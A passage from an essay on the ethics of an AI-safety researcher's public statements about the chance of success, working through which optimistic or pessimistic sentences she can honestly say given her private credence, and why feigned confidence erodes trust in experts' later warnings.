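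| Sentence | What must be true for it to be honest | Can she say it? |
|---|---|---|
| "We will succeed" | After speaking, her credence is close to 1, or everyone hears the words as a cheer | Not as a forecast |
| "We will probably succeed" | After speaking, her credence is above 0.5 and close to the figure listeners hear | No, unless *a* is close to 1 |
| "We can succeed" | She sees a realistic way to succeed, and listeners don't hear "can" as "probably will" | Yes |
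| "If we act, the odds are good" | She says what action she means, thinks it would raise the chance well above 0.5, and doesn't hide how unlikely it is | Only if she thinks the action is unlikely |
| "I am committed to this" | She intends to keep working when it becomes costly, and is able to | Yes |
| "I think we will probably fail, and here is what would help" | She still expects failure after saying so, and the help would make a real difference | Yes |

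The setting can change what "we will succeed" means. At the 2014 football World Cup, American supporters chanted "I believe that we will win", and nobody accused them of lying when their team was eliminated. But an audience that comes to hear an AI expert reasonably takes her words as a forecast.

"We can succeed" is true at any chance above zero, so the researcher needs to pay attention to how people interpret it. It is useful news to a listener who thinks failure is certain, but it may sound like reassurance to one who is wondering how worried to be. If that listener asks how likely success is, she should tell him.

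"If we act, the odds are good" is more demanding than it looks, because it has to fit with her overall credence. If *q* is the chance that people act, then

0.20 = *q* × chance if they act + (1 − *q*) × chance if they don't

Suppose she thinks it is an even bet whether people will act. Then the chance of success if they do act can be at most 0.40, even if success is impossible otherwise, and 0.40 isn't good. If "good" means at least 0.70, she can honestly call that chance good only if she puts *q*, the probability that people will act, below about 0.29. For example, she might give success a chance of 0.70 with a strong international agreement and 0.05 without one, and put the chance of an agreement at 0.23. She would then mislead people if she mentioned her optimism about what an agreement could achieve but not her doubt that there will be one.

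She must also mean that the agreement would *cause* the improvement. Governments might sign one only if the technical problem turns out to be easy. Success would then be more likely with an agreement than without one, even if the agreement did very little.

If she gets this right, her listeners can respond to the sentence without making it inaccurate. Suppose her speech helps to raise the chance of an agreement from 23 to 50 per cent. The overall chance of success rises from 20 to about 38 per cent, but it is still 70 per cent with an agreement and 5 per cent without one. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts for this reason, and adds that they show decision-makers how much they can change. Such forecasts might also explain some of the disagreement among experts about AI, if some assume that governments will regulate strictly and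 others assume that they won't.

"I am committed to this" is about the researcher's own conduct. As with Marušić's promises against the evidence, she can say it sincerely even if she has a record of giving up, as long as carrying on is up to her. She would mislead people if she used it to dodge a direct question about the odds.

The pessimistic sentence has to meet the same standard as the cheerful ones. If she expects her warning to make success likely, she should say "we will probably fail unless we change course." Her frankness may also reduce the chance of success. If listeners take "probably fail" to mean a 0.10 chance of success and *a* is 0.3, the actual chance falls to 0.17, compared with 0.41 if she had projected confidence. That would be a terrible loss, but it assumes that one speech can have an enormous effect. With *a* at 0.01, the difference is 0.8 of a percentage point.

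### What happens if her real estimate comes out

A researcher who says 0.90 in public has probably given colleagues a different number. Any of those colleagues might repeat it, as Jacob Coxon did in general terms when he left Anthropic.

Suppose her confident speech has a pull of 0.01 and so raises the chance of success by 0.7 of a percentage point. Suppose also that in two years she will discover that a particular AI system is dangerous, and that her warning would raise the chance by 2 points if people believed it. If exposure would make them ignore her, her speech does more harm than good whenever the chance of exposure before then is above 35 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the loss of a later warning can easily outweigh a small gain now.

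If her listeners found out that she was feigning confidence, they would distrust her warnings as well as her reassurances. They would have learned that she says whatever she thinks will make people work harder, and warnings can do that too.

Feigned confidence would also hurt experts who are sincerely optimistic. Suppose half of all experts think success is likely and half think it is unlikely. If all of them are honest, a listener can trust that any expert who predicts success means it. If half of the pessimists also predict success, the chance that a confident expert means it falls to two in three. If all of the pessimists do, the chance is one in two, and the listener learns nothing from the prediction. The optimists can then no longer reassure anyone, even if they are right. Confident statements also lose their influence on listeners who understand this, so feigning confidence works best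 while few experts do it and nobody has noticed.

If Helgason and Effron's results apply here, the public might forgive her, particularly people who liked what she said. But someone who excuses her for saying 0.90 will still wonder what she means the next time she says it.
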